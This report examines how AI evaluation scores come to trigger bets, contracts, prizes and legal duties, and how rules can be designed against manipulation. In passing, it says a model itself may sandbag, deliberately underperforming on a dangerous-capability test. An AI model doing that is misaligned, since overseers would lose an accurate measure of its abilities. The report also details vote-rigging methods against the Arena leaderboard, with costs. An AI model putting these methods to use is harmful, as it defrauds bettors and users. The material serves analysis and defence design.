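# When AI test results trigger contracts and legal duties: incentives to manipulate, and the design of audits, disputes and fallbacks

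## How a test result becomes a trigger

An AI *evaluation* is any procedure that measures an AI system and yields a result. The result may be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a place on a leaderboard, the finding of an expert panel, or an estimate of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers built most evaluations to compare systems and track progress, but payments and legal duties now depend on them too. Traders bet on leaderboard ranks, companies write capability tests into contracts, and legislators use measurements to decide which models a law covers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols, and that leading AI companies have tied their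 release decisions to internal capability thresholds.

The leaderboard of Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, serves both purposes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses a statistical method to convert the votes into ratings. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* explains that a strong model gains few points under this method for beating a weak one. On November 22, 2026, after 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a rating of 1,527, seven points above another Google model. Someone who uses that table to choose a chatbot loses little if the order is wrong.

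Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, has used the same leaderboard to decide payouts. Its *TOPMODEL* contract pays one dollar if a named model holds the top rank at 10:00 AM Eastern time on a set date, and nothing otherwise. Kalshi disregards any revision Arena makes after that time. If Arena's staff find at noon that fake votes lifted the winner, they can correct the leaderboard, but the correction does not by itself change who gets paid.

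Kalshi's payout rule is a *trigger*, a rule that attaches a payment, a right or a duty to an evaluation result. A trigger takes effect at its *threshold*, which here is first place and elsewhere might be a score of 50 or a quantity of compute. The *settlement source* is the published figure that determines the payment under a contract. A party's *stake* is how much more it receives if the result falls on the side it prefers than if it doesn't. A trader with 1,000 TOPMODEL contracts has a stake of $1,000, whatever the contracts cost, because winning pays $1,000 more than losing.

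A developer can also have a stake in avoiding a duty. If it must add expensive safeguards once its model passes a test of dangerous abilities, it benefits from a low score. It may get one through *sandbagging*, which means deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer or the model itself chooses it.

### Four roles

Every trigger involves a party whose system is tested, an evaluator who produces the result, people who gain or lose by it, and someone who decides disputes. In the TOPMODEL contract, Google and its competitors are the tested parties, and the traders gain or lose. The evaluator is Arena, under the name of LMSYS, the research group that started it. Kalshi decides disputes. It may review an outcome before settlement at its sole discretion, and it sets the payouts if nobody can determine the rank on the day. That second power is a *fallback*, a rule for when the evaluation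 is missing, disputed, corrupted or no longer meaningful.

Separating roles protects a test result because a party that wants a false one has to get it past somebody with no reason to help. That protection is lost when one body holds two roles. An evaluator who also bets on the result can easily tip a close one, and is the person least likely to report the manipulation. A developer that grades its own model can choose the prompts, the model version and the number of attempts. An arbiter with money on the outcome can let an error stand, however careful the testing was. Even a fee can do some of this damage, and Dave and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when evaluators take payment from, or sell services to, the companies whose models they test.

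Some rules try to keep the roles apart. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, a listing for a bet on an Arena score, bars the evaluator's employees and anyone who holds material non-public information from trading. Independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work, including rules on pay that depends on the result and on when an evaluator should step aside. But the separation is far from complete. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) observes that a small number of organisations produce most of the tests used in serious comparisons of leading models, and that most of these organisations have some tie of employment, funding or access to the systems they evaluate.

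### False and missed triggers

A trigger can go wrong without any cheating, because a test result is only an estimate of a true value. The result may cross the threshold when the true value does not (a *false trigger*), or fail to cross it when the true value does (a *missed trigger*).

Suppose that a model's true score, the average it would reach over endlessly many runs, is 48, and the threshold is 50. Test results follow a bell curve around the true score, with a standard error (typical deviation) of 3 points. The threshold is then two-thirds of a standard error above the true score, so about 25% of tests would cross it by chance.

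If the developer instead takes four independent tests and submits the best result, the chance that at least one reaches 50 rises to about 69%. Each result has a 0.7475 probability of staying below 50, so the probability that all four do is 0.7475⁴, or about 0.31. The model has not improved, and each of the four tests is as accurate as the single one was.

Other ways of counting give very different error rates. The table compares the model with a true score of 48, which should stay below the threshold, to one with a true score of 52, which should cross it.

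| Which result counts | False trigger (true score 48) | Missed trigger (true score 52) |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 25% | 25% |
| Best of four tests | 69% | 0.4% |
| Worst of four tests | 0.4% | 69% |
| Average of four tests | 9% | 9% |
| One test, with a result of 53 required | 5% | 63% |

Averaging reduces both false and missed triggers, since the average of four results has a standard error of only 1.5. Requiring a higher result makes false triggers less likely but missed triggers more likely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error would do. A false trigger may result in the wrong company receiving a prize, while a missed one may leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

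Selecting the best result is common enough in AI that Dave and colleagues built it into a simulation of the evaluation market, in which a developer's published score is the highest it has reached so far. Picking a different model for each test is less innocent. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 team did this and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

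Averaging removes only random error. Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Bias can arise when test questions leak into the data on which developers train a model. If a leak adds three points to the model whose true score of 48 is below the threshold, repeating the test makes the wrong result more likely. The model crosses the threshold 63% of the time on a single test, 75% of the time on the average of four tests, and almost always on the average of a hundred.

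### When manipulation pays

A party that wants a particular result can exploit the noise, as in the best-of-four case, or introduce a bias. Whether it gains by doing so comes down to an inequality:

Δp × S > C + q × P

Δp is the amount by which manipulation raises the probability of the preferred result, and S is the stake, so the left side is the expected gain. On the right, C is the *manipulation cost*, which is what a party must spend to change the result without changing the quality the test is supposed to measure. The chance of being caught is q, and P is the penalty, which can include lost business and reputation as well as fines. Manipulation is profitable when the left side is larger.

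Suppose crossing the threshold is worth $100,000 to the earlier developer with a true score of 48. Three extra tests raise the chance of crossing from 25% to 69%, so Δp is about 0.44 and the expected gain is about $44,000. If the extra tests cost $15,000 and no rule forbids them, the developer gains about $29,000 on average. Now suppose the contract bans undisclosed retesting, with a penalty of $200,000. At a 10% chance of detection, the tests and the expected penalty together cost $35,000, which is still too little to deter the developer. At a 20% chance, they cost $55,000, and the extra tests no longer pay. If crossing were worth only $10,000, the expected gain would be about $4,400, so the extra tests would not pay even without the ban.

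The inequality assumes a party that cares only about expected money, and nobody can measure its terms precisely. The hardest to measure is q, because successful manipulation leaves no record. Still, the inequality separates the things a rule writer can change. Secret test questions raise C, audits raise q, and a cap on bets limits S. Corrections reduce Δp if the payment follows the corrected result, because a manipulation exposed in time then has no effect on the payment. Contracts that exclude later revisions lose much of that protection.

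Esposito and Zhang reach a compatible conclusion in a formal model, where a firm's incentive to influence a benchmark's design grows as the stakes rise and as the design process becomes more open to influence. A firm can get the same benefit from influencing which questions go into the test as from altering a score.

High test scores are valuable to companies even when the only reward is attention. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to reach top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Extra computation can produce real improvements, so this spending is not necessarily manipulation. But it suggests that a similar cost would not deter a large developer from manipulating a test when a contract is at stake.

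### Why a good research test can be a poor trigger

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens to a measure when people start to act on it. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart's account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), traces the law to monetary policy, where the relationships that broke down most severely seemed to be those involving the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

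In one of Campbell's examples, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, higher test scores effectively triggered payment to contractors, who taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was a better score on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators where teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once the score itself became the goal.

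Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Jobs and power had always depended on votes, while for a long time very little had depended on the census. A research benchmark is in much the same position as that census. Its designers check that it tracks real ability while little depends on the score, so their evidence doesn't show how well it will hold up once somebody has a reason to manipulate it. The designers largely determine how hard the test is to manipulate, but they can't control the stakes, which come later from other people's bets, contracts and laws, all of which can rest on the same score.

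Researchers can also leave a question open, but a trigger has to produce an answer. A version of the Arena board that includes margins of error rates the top two models at 1526±10 and 1522±5 (95% confidence intervals) and shows that either could rank anywhere from first to third. If the two were equally good and their errors independent, their ratings would still differ by four points or more nearly half the time. A researcher would call this a tie, but Kalshi has to pay somebody. Its terms break a tie in rank by the rating itself, ignoring the margin of error that produced the tie, then by the number of votes, and finally by which model came out earlier.

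Publishing a test's questions lets other researchers repeat it, but also lets developers train on the answers, on purpose or by accident. *Benchmarking is Broken* cites interviews by The Markup, an investigative newsroom, which found that many widely used benchmarks are years old and so more likely to have ended up in training data. In Esposito and Zhang's model, publishing questions still in use lowers a benchmark's validity, while publishing the methods, the evaluators' credentials and the checks for leaked questions raises it.

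## Prediction markets settled on AI leaderboards

Kalshi is a prediction market, an exchange where the price of a contract serves as a forecast. If a winning contract pays one dollar, a price of ten cents implies that traders give the event about a 10% chance. Trading on exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Contracts on AI rankings are a small part of this trading. Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket have used Arena's text leaderboard to settle such contracts.

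### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each AI model gets a single number, and the difference between two numbers determines how often users should prefer one model to the other. In the form that Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give for Arena's scale, the chance that a user prefers model A to model B is

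1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes. The seven-point lead that Gemini 4 Carbon held on November 22, 2026 corresponds to 51%.

Arena's software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Because it fits all the ratings together, each model's rating depends partly on votes between other models. If users begin to prefer model B to model C, B's rating rises, and model A's past wins over B raise A's rating more. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method gives old and new votes equal weight.

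Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to rank a model only if the general public can use it and its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena typically shows public models equally often, with some adjustments, and reweights the votes so that a model gains nothing from appearing more often than others. It publishes its code and some of its data, which outsiders can use to check the arithmetic but not whether voters were sincere.

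Arena also offers a setting called style control, which estimates how much an answer's length and formatting influenced voters and removes that effect from the ratings. The same votes can therefore produce two different rankings.

### Kalshi's contract

A February 2026 copy of Kalshi's TOPMODEL terms defines the settlement source as the "LMSYS Chatbot Arena LLM leaderboard". The web address is included for convenience and isn't binding, so the contract still applies if the address changes. It also still covers a model that is renamed. The terms have no specific rule for a change in Arena's statistical method, which could reorder the models without any new votes.

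The winner is the model with the best "Rank (UB)" (upper bound). A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score higher than it by more than the margins of error, so several models can share first place before the tie-breaks apply.

Trading continues until Kalshi reads the leaderboard at 10:00 AM, so traders can watch the ranking and buy until the last minute. Manipulators need a false ranking to last only until that reading, and the later they cast the fake votes, the less time Arena has to find them.

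Kalshi has a reason to ignore later revisions to Arena's ratings. The ratings change whenever people vote, and traders couldn't safely spend their winnings if next month's ratings could reverse the result. If the votes were fraudulent, the remedy is a review by Kalshi, which has to begin before settlement, normally no later than the following day. Someone therefore has to notice the fraud and persuade Kalshi to act within about a day.

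The terms also set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member for each strike (each named model). In US futures markets, traders may exceed such a level, but they may then have to answer the exchange's questions and stop adding to the position. Because the level applies to each model separately, a trader can bet on one model and against its rivals while staying below the level on each.

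### Polymarket's variations

Polymarket's contracts use the same leaderboard but can produce different winners. Its *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* pays on the company with the highest-ranked model at noon Eastern time on December 31, with style control off. If companies tie on rank, Polymarket compares their scores, including any unrounded values in the underlying data. If they are still tied, it uses alphabetical order, which would put Google ahead of xAI.

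For April 17, 2026, Polymarket offered separate markets for Arena's two style-control settings. *Will Muse Spark be the top AI model on April 17 2026* used the scores with style control on. A second market, reproduced in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17 style control off*, used the scores with style control off at the same hour. Different models could have won the two markets without any error by Arena.

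Both April markets settled ties by the alphabetical order of model names, and neither market's rules mentioned unrounded scores. If two equally good models had the margins of error of the top two in November 2026 (±10 and ±5), their ratings, displayed as whole numbers, would tie about 7% of the time.

Other contracts pay at least part of the dollar when a company ties for first. Polymarket's *Will Mistral have a #1 AI model by December 31 2026* resolves to "Yes" if Mistral ties for first. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, which uses coding scores from another benchmark, LiveBench, divides the dollar among the tied companies. Dividing the payout weakens the incentive to manipulate scores, because a tiny score change that breaks a two-way tie gains a trader 50 cents per contract instead of a dollar.

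| Contract | Figure used | When it counts | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, top model | Rank (UB) | 10:00 AM on a set date | Higher rating, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Polymarket, best company | Rank, style control off | Noon on December 31, 2026 | Higher unrounded score, then company name |
| Polymarket, top model in April | Score, style control on | Noon on April 17, 2026 | Model name |
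| Polymarket, Mistral first | Rank, style control off | Any time up to December 31, 2026 | Counts as "Yes" |
| Kalshi, coding | LiveBench coding average | 10:00 AM on a set date | Payout divided |

When a result counts matters as much as how ties are broken. The Mistral contract pays if the company reaches first place at any moment before the deadline, and so does the Kalshi market in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year*. These contracts give a model many chances to cross the threshold by luck, much as a developer gains from submitting the best of several tests. They also let a manipulator choose the easiest day, whereas a fixed date requires the manipulator to succeed at a time known in advance, when Arena could watch more closely.

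The markets also have different fallbacks for when the leaderboard is unavailable. If Arena's site is down at noon on December 31, Polymarket's best-company market stays open until the site returns, and if it never does, Polymarket uses another source. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* reproduces a market on whether any model will reach a given rating. That market resolves to "No" if the leaderboard disappears permanently, so holders of "No" contracts would profit from Arena's closure, whatever the models could do. When traders contest an outcome on Polymarket, holders of a crypto token can vote on it.

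### How many votes it takes

Researchers have estimated the cost of moving a model up the leaderboard. They added simulated votes to real voting records and did not interfere with the live site.

An attacker first has to identify Arena's anonymous models, because a vote for an unknown model is as likely to hurt the one the attacker wants to promote as to help it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models and found that simple classifiers could detect whether a chosen model had written an answer, with over 95% accuracy for most of the models. They then simulated an attacker who votes for the chosen model whenever it seems to be present and otherwise abstains.

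In this simulation, 696 votes moved the second-placed model to first. The third-placed model needed 1,668 votes, and the fifth-placed one 3,127. Arena picks models almost at random, so the target model seldom appears, and the 696 votes required about 45,000 interactions, or 65 prompts for each useful vote.

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by adding the costs of user accounts, interactions and a one-time classifier. Without any defences, one account would be enough and interactions would be nearly free, so the main cost would be about $440 for the classifier. Arena has always had some defences, including bot detection. Logins make each account more expensive, usage limits force an attacker to obtain more accounts, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) add a cost to each interaction. Rejecting repeated prompts could have a larger effect, since the researchers estimate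 that a new prompt and a matching classifier cost about $2.20. If all 45,000 interactions needed a new prompt, the total would be $99,000.

The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on these defences. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because the researchers also found that attackers who imitate ordinary voters are hard to detect. They concluded that no defence could stop an adversary with enough money to hire many real people.

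Min and colleagues looked for an attack that needed fewer votes. With more than 190 models on the site, only about 1% of new comparisons involve any particular one. But every vote affects every rating, so an attacker can also use the other 99%. The researchers worked with about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, treating a tenth of the votes as ones that honest users cast during the attack. After 20,000 manipulated votes, the attack that used only comparisons involving the target model raised it four places on average, while attacks that used every comparison raised it about ten.

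Some models rose in rank after only hundreds of manipulated votes. But most of the models in these experiments started far down the table, where many ratings are close together and a small gain can move a model past several competitors. The results therefore don't show that a few hundred votes would put a model first. The vote counts also aren't directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who counted only the votes cast after the classifier recognised its target, whereas Min and colleagues counted every comparison.

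In their tests of defences, suspending users who kept repeating the same choice removed 80% of the gain from one crude attack. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past win rates was less effective, and the better attacks still gained six or seven places.

Fleisig and colleagues, writing in November 2026, used about 100,000 votes on 55 models to show that someone may be able to manipulate a leaderboard without casting a dishonest vote. They built on earlier research showing that the Bradley–Terry method behaves like the Borda count, an election rule that awards candidates points for every rival they beat. Borda elections have two well-known weaknesses besides tactical voting. Someone can enter extra candidates that take points from a rival, and the result depends on which voters turn out.

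Adding copies of existing models to a leaderboard is like adding candidates to an election. If model A usually beats C and C usually beats B, adding more models like C helps A relative to B. Ten added copies lifted some models by up to 15 places, although most gains were between one and seven. Choosing the prompts is like changing who turns out to vote. A model that is unusually good in one language gains if more people write in that language, even if they all vote for the answer they prefer. Extra comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. Combining extra models with selected prompts produced gains of up to 45 places.

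Votes that reflect real preferences are hard for a fraud detector to catch, and an exchange may not be able to call them fraudulent, so the defence has to come from how the ratings are calculated. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving groups of prompts equal weight, so that a flood of questions in one language has less effect. They also tested a version of the ratings that gives more weight to wins by strong models. Under this version, the largest gain from extra models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

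Arena's main board has many more votes than this dataset, and the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the dataset. The text board had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, and 2% of that would be 184,000.

That figure may be far too high for a race between new models, because the number of votes needed depends mostly on how many the model already has. A model that wins half its comparisons against equally strong opponents must raise its win rate to 51% to gain seven points. This takes extra wins equal to about 2% of its existing votes, or 100 wins for a model with 5,000 votes and 1,000 for one with 50,000. The simulation by Huang and colleagues fits this pattern, since it used 696 votes, 3.5% of the second-placed model's total. Traders often bet on new releases, which start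 with few votes.

### Private testing

Developers can also benefit from chance without fake votes. Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels and sends them the results privately. If a company tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score, that score will, on average, reflect good luck as well as quality.

Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). As Fleisig and colleagues summarise the criticism, private testing gave some companies more data than others, and Arena sampled models unevenly and retired some of them silently. Arena, writing as LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said larger companies submitted more because they built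 more models.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains by choosing among variants. The critics illustrated the effect with a simulation in which the gain exceeded 100 points. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Sampling error alone gives a similar figure. If 50 equally good variants each had 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the top scorer would be rated about 14 points too high on average. LMArena added that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive, and that any larger gain must come from a better model.

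Arena's objection to the 100-point figure is convincing. An 11-point error hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but it can decide a bet. The top two models in November 2026 were seven points apart, so an 11-point error could have reversed their order if the contract's deadline had passed before enough new votes came in to correct it.

The critics had also reported a 112% performance gain from training on Arena's data. LMArena pointed out that this experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge. The experiment therefore did not measure how much the same training would improve a rating based on human votes.

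In a separate controversy, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025 that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the version it released. Under Arena's current policy, in a copy from October 2026, a developer whose model appears on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and public versions are identical, and must release the model within two weeks. Arena removes the model if either condition fails.

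Arena's policy still allows developers to test several variants privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. In its reply to the critics, Arena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, but the current policy gives no number.

None of this protects bettors unless their contracts take account of it. Neither Kalshi's TOPMODEL terms nor Polymarket's rules for the end of 2026 exclude preliminary scores. If a model leads the board on the contract's date and Arena removes it two weeks later because the public version is different, Kalshi will normally have paid already.

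### What a false first place is worth

In 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have profited from Arena bets by rigging votes with an automated script. Other users discussing the post put the profit at between $10,000 and $15,000. Arena disputed the account and pointed to its defences against automated voting. Some commenters noticed that Arena described what its defences would do in general but did not say it had blocked these particular votes. That omission is not evidence that the attack worked, and the user's claim remains unverified.

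A profit of that size is plausible, at least arithmetically. Suppose a trader buys 25,000 TOPMODEL contracts at ten cents each, for $2,500. The contracts pay $25,000 if the model finishes first. If manipulation raises the chance of winning from 10% to 60%, the expected payout rises from $2,500 to $15,000. If the manipulation takes 1,000 votes, the expected gain of $12,500 comes to $12.50 a vote.

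Whether the trader profits depends on the site's defences. Attacking an undefended site costs $440, which leaves $12,060 of the expected $12,500 gain. A $100,000 penalty would cancel that profit only if the chance of being caught were at least 12%. If the attack needs 45,000 interactions, the $12,500 works out to 28 cents per interaction, so requiring fresh prompts at $2.20 each would cause the trader a heavy loss.

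The size of the market also limits how much a manipulator can win. A trader can't win $25,000 unless others are willing to lose it, and large purchases push up the price. A recent copy of Polymarket's best-company market showed about $10,000 in total trading among 89 traders, and the Mistral market had about $1,000. The market on Arena scores was larger, at $95,000 across five thresholds. At these sizes, a careful attack might cost more than it could earn.

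Larger markets would change that calculation, and so might how Kalshi measures a position. The TOPMODEL terms do not specify whether the $25,000 refers to the price of the contracts or their payout. If it refers to the price, a trader buying at ten cents could hold contracts that pay out up to $250,000 before reaching the accountability level.

### The Spotify episode

The closest observed parallel is a June 2026 Kalshi market on which song would be the most streamed on Spotify in the United States that month. Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* reported that traders had priced Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" below 3%, so a winning bet would have paid about 30 times its cost. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reported that the song's streams rose by nearly 70% between June 28 and 29, moving it from fourth to first on Spotify's daily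 US chart.

The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) credits Caleb Davies, a frequent bettor who follows music, with first making the unusual streaming public. Spotify investigated, concluded that bots had produced some of the streams, and removed about 500,000 of them.

Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* reports that Kalshi had already settled the market on the inflated figures and paid the winners, after about $3 million in trading. Spotify's correction still affected the chart and the royalties, since the company does not pay royalties on manipulated streams, but it did not reverse the bets.

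Bots certainly inflated the count, but the reports did not establish that a bettor controlled them. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation* found no suggestion that Todd or his team took part, and Kalshi was still investigating when the news reports appeared in early July. Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) described the manipulation for profit as alleged. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by a company that sells bot protection, acknowledges that no public proof connects the streams to the bet.

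Castle lists markets on Arena's leaderboard among those open to the same kind of attack. Like markets on song streams, they pay out based on a count of anonymous actions on somebody else's website at a fixed time. But streams are probably easier to fake than useful votes, because a bot can pick the song it plays, while a voter on Arena can't choose which models appear.

Kalshi had announced new integrity measures on June 9, less than three weeks before the surge, including risk scores for markets more prone to insider trading or manipulation. The payout still went ahead, and an outside trader seems to have found the anomaly before either company acted on it.

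### Betting with inside knowledge

Some people can profit without changing any result, because they learn it early. A developer learns from Arena's private tests roughly where its unreleased model will rank, and its employees know the release date. OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

Google has faced a similar suspicion. InGame described a Polymarket user who made over $1 million in a day on markets about Google's most-searched people of 2025 and won 22 of 23 bets. One bet turned $10,647 into nearly $200,000. A user of the social network X alleged that the bettor was a Google insider. The accusation rested largely on the pattern of bets, which is consistent with inside knowledge but does not prove it.

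Betting on inside information takes money from less informed traders but leaves the ranking accurate. It can become manipulation if the bettor also influences the outcome. An employee who has bet against their company's model could argue for releasing it one day after the contract's deadline, and nothing on the leaderboard would look wrong.

Solflare lists two trading bans in the Kalshi market, one on the evaluator's employees and one on anyone with material non-public information. The first is easier to enforce because an exchange can compare traders' names with a staff list. The second covers developers' employees only if they have such information, which an outsider may struggle to prove. Their employers can better investigate this because they know who had access to the test results.

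### The US rules

American law gives exchanges the first responsibility for preventing manipulation. A registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must monitor trading in real time, as the law firm Katten explains in its commentary *Game Plan or Game Changer*. The CFTC reminded exchanges of these duties in a 2026 advisory.

An exchange could argue that Arena contracts meet the standard by pointing to Arena's defences, the lack of a confirmed attack, and markets so small that manipulation would seldom be profitable. A critic could respond with the simulations, and add that settling on a single reading of an unverified public vote makes an attack easier. Because the standard applies to the contract as well as the leaderboard, an exchange could strengthen its case by changing the terms. For example, using an average over several days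 or waiting for Arena to check the votes would make a brief surge less valuable.

The CFTC's main proposal of 2026 instead addressed when an event contract is contrary to the public interest. The CFTC published it on June 12 and took comments until July 27. The proposal is based on a special rule for contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The CFTC proposed to consider whether the prices of such a contract provide useful information, whether the contract threatens market integrity and whether the exchange can administer it properly.

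A ranking of chatbots does not obviously fall into any of these categories. Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) lists contracts that the proposal would generally exclude from the special rule, such as those on economic indicators, elections and award contests. AI leaderboards are not listed, although award contests are fairly similar. K&L Gates' *Rewriting the Rulebook* interprets the proposal as a bid for broad authority, including the power to decide which contracts are readily susceptible to manipulation. For leaderboard markets, the existing duty on exchanges probably matters more than the special rule.

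On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved the final rule, which amends Regulation 40.11 and adds an appendix on event contracts involving the listed activities, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

A less prominent rule may do more to expose manipulation. On November 23, the Commission announced new reporting requirements for certain fully collateralised event contracts, in which traders put up the full amount they could lose (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From January 29, 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should make it easier to find out who profited from a suspicious result. To connect that person with fake votes, an investigator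 would also need records from Arena, which has no part in the bets and is not an exchange under the CFTC's rules.

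## Prizes and insurance that pay on a model's score

Most people who bet on a leaderboard don't help build the models. A prize contestant builds the tested system, and the holder of an AI insurance policy usually sells or runs it, so both can influence the result more easily than bettors can. The contestant gains from a high score, but the policyholder can gain from a low one, because performance insurance pays when a model does worse than agreed.

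### The ARC Prize

In 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It offered $700,000 to teams whose programs solved at least 85% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one small coloured grid turning into another. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed.

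Hiding the puzzles had not been enough in earlier contests. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that teams can change a program, see whether its score moves, and gradually work out what the hidden puzzles are like. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) discusses the same weakness in other contests and cites research by Blum and Hardt showing that a developer can tune a system to a private test this way without seeing it.

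Under the 2025 rules, the leaderboard therefore showed scores on 120 "semi-private" tasks during the contest. After the deadline, ARC Prize scored the programs once on 120 other tasks, and only those scores counted for the prizes. Tuning a program to the quirks of the leaderboard tasks did not raise its final score. But contestants had to wait to learn whether they had crossed the threshold. In 2026, submissions closed on November 2 and the results came out on December 4.

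Programs in the contest also run without internet access. This stops them from sending the hidden tasks to their authors or asking an outside model for answers, but it excludes every model that runs only on its developer's servers. ARC Prize tests those models separately, for no prize money, and has to show them the semi-private tasks. It relies on agreements that their developers will not retain the data, and replaces the benchmark roughly once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private ones have leaked.

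The ARC Prize's computing budget, worth about $50 in 2025, stops a rich team from buying a win with long searches. It also makes the winning score a poor guide to what AI can do. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winner solved 24% of the private tasks at 20 cents per task. They also verified that a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per task. A contract triggered when any AI system reached a set level on this benchmark would have had to use the second figure.

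None of these rules stops developers from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. They took this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material. They could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose, or how much it raised the score.

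Teams competing for the ARC Prize must publish their code before they see their private scores. Anyone can then look for tricks and try to reproduce the result, and a team can't wait for a winning score before deciding whether to reveal its method. Companies that want to keep their methods secret stay out. ARC Prize's technical team also reviews entries, and ARC Prize awards the money at its "sole discretion". This lets it reject a program that breaks the spirit of the contest in a way nobody foresaw, but it also means a score of 85% does not guarantee payment.

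A program can reach the threshold, which corresponds to 102 of the 120 private tasks, partly by luck. If each task is an independent success or failure, a program that would solve 82% of an endless supply of similar tasks has about a 23% chance of solving at least 102 of the 120. More tasks would reduce this error, but people have to invent and test each one.

ARC Prize also reduced how much money depended on the score. A pre-launch version of its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which sets out the terms for 2026, offered $425,000 for first place, subject to an interview and other conditions, and $200,000 for reaching 85%. By June, ARC Prize had cut the payment for reaching 85% to $150,000 and set aside $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six criteria. These changes made a false score worth less and gave the judges' opinions more weight.

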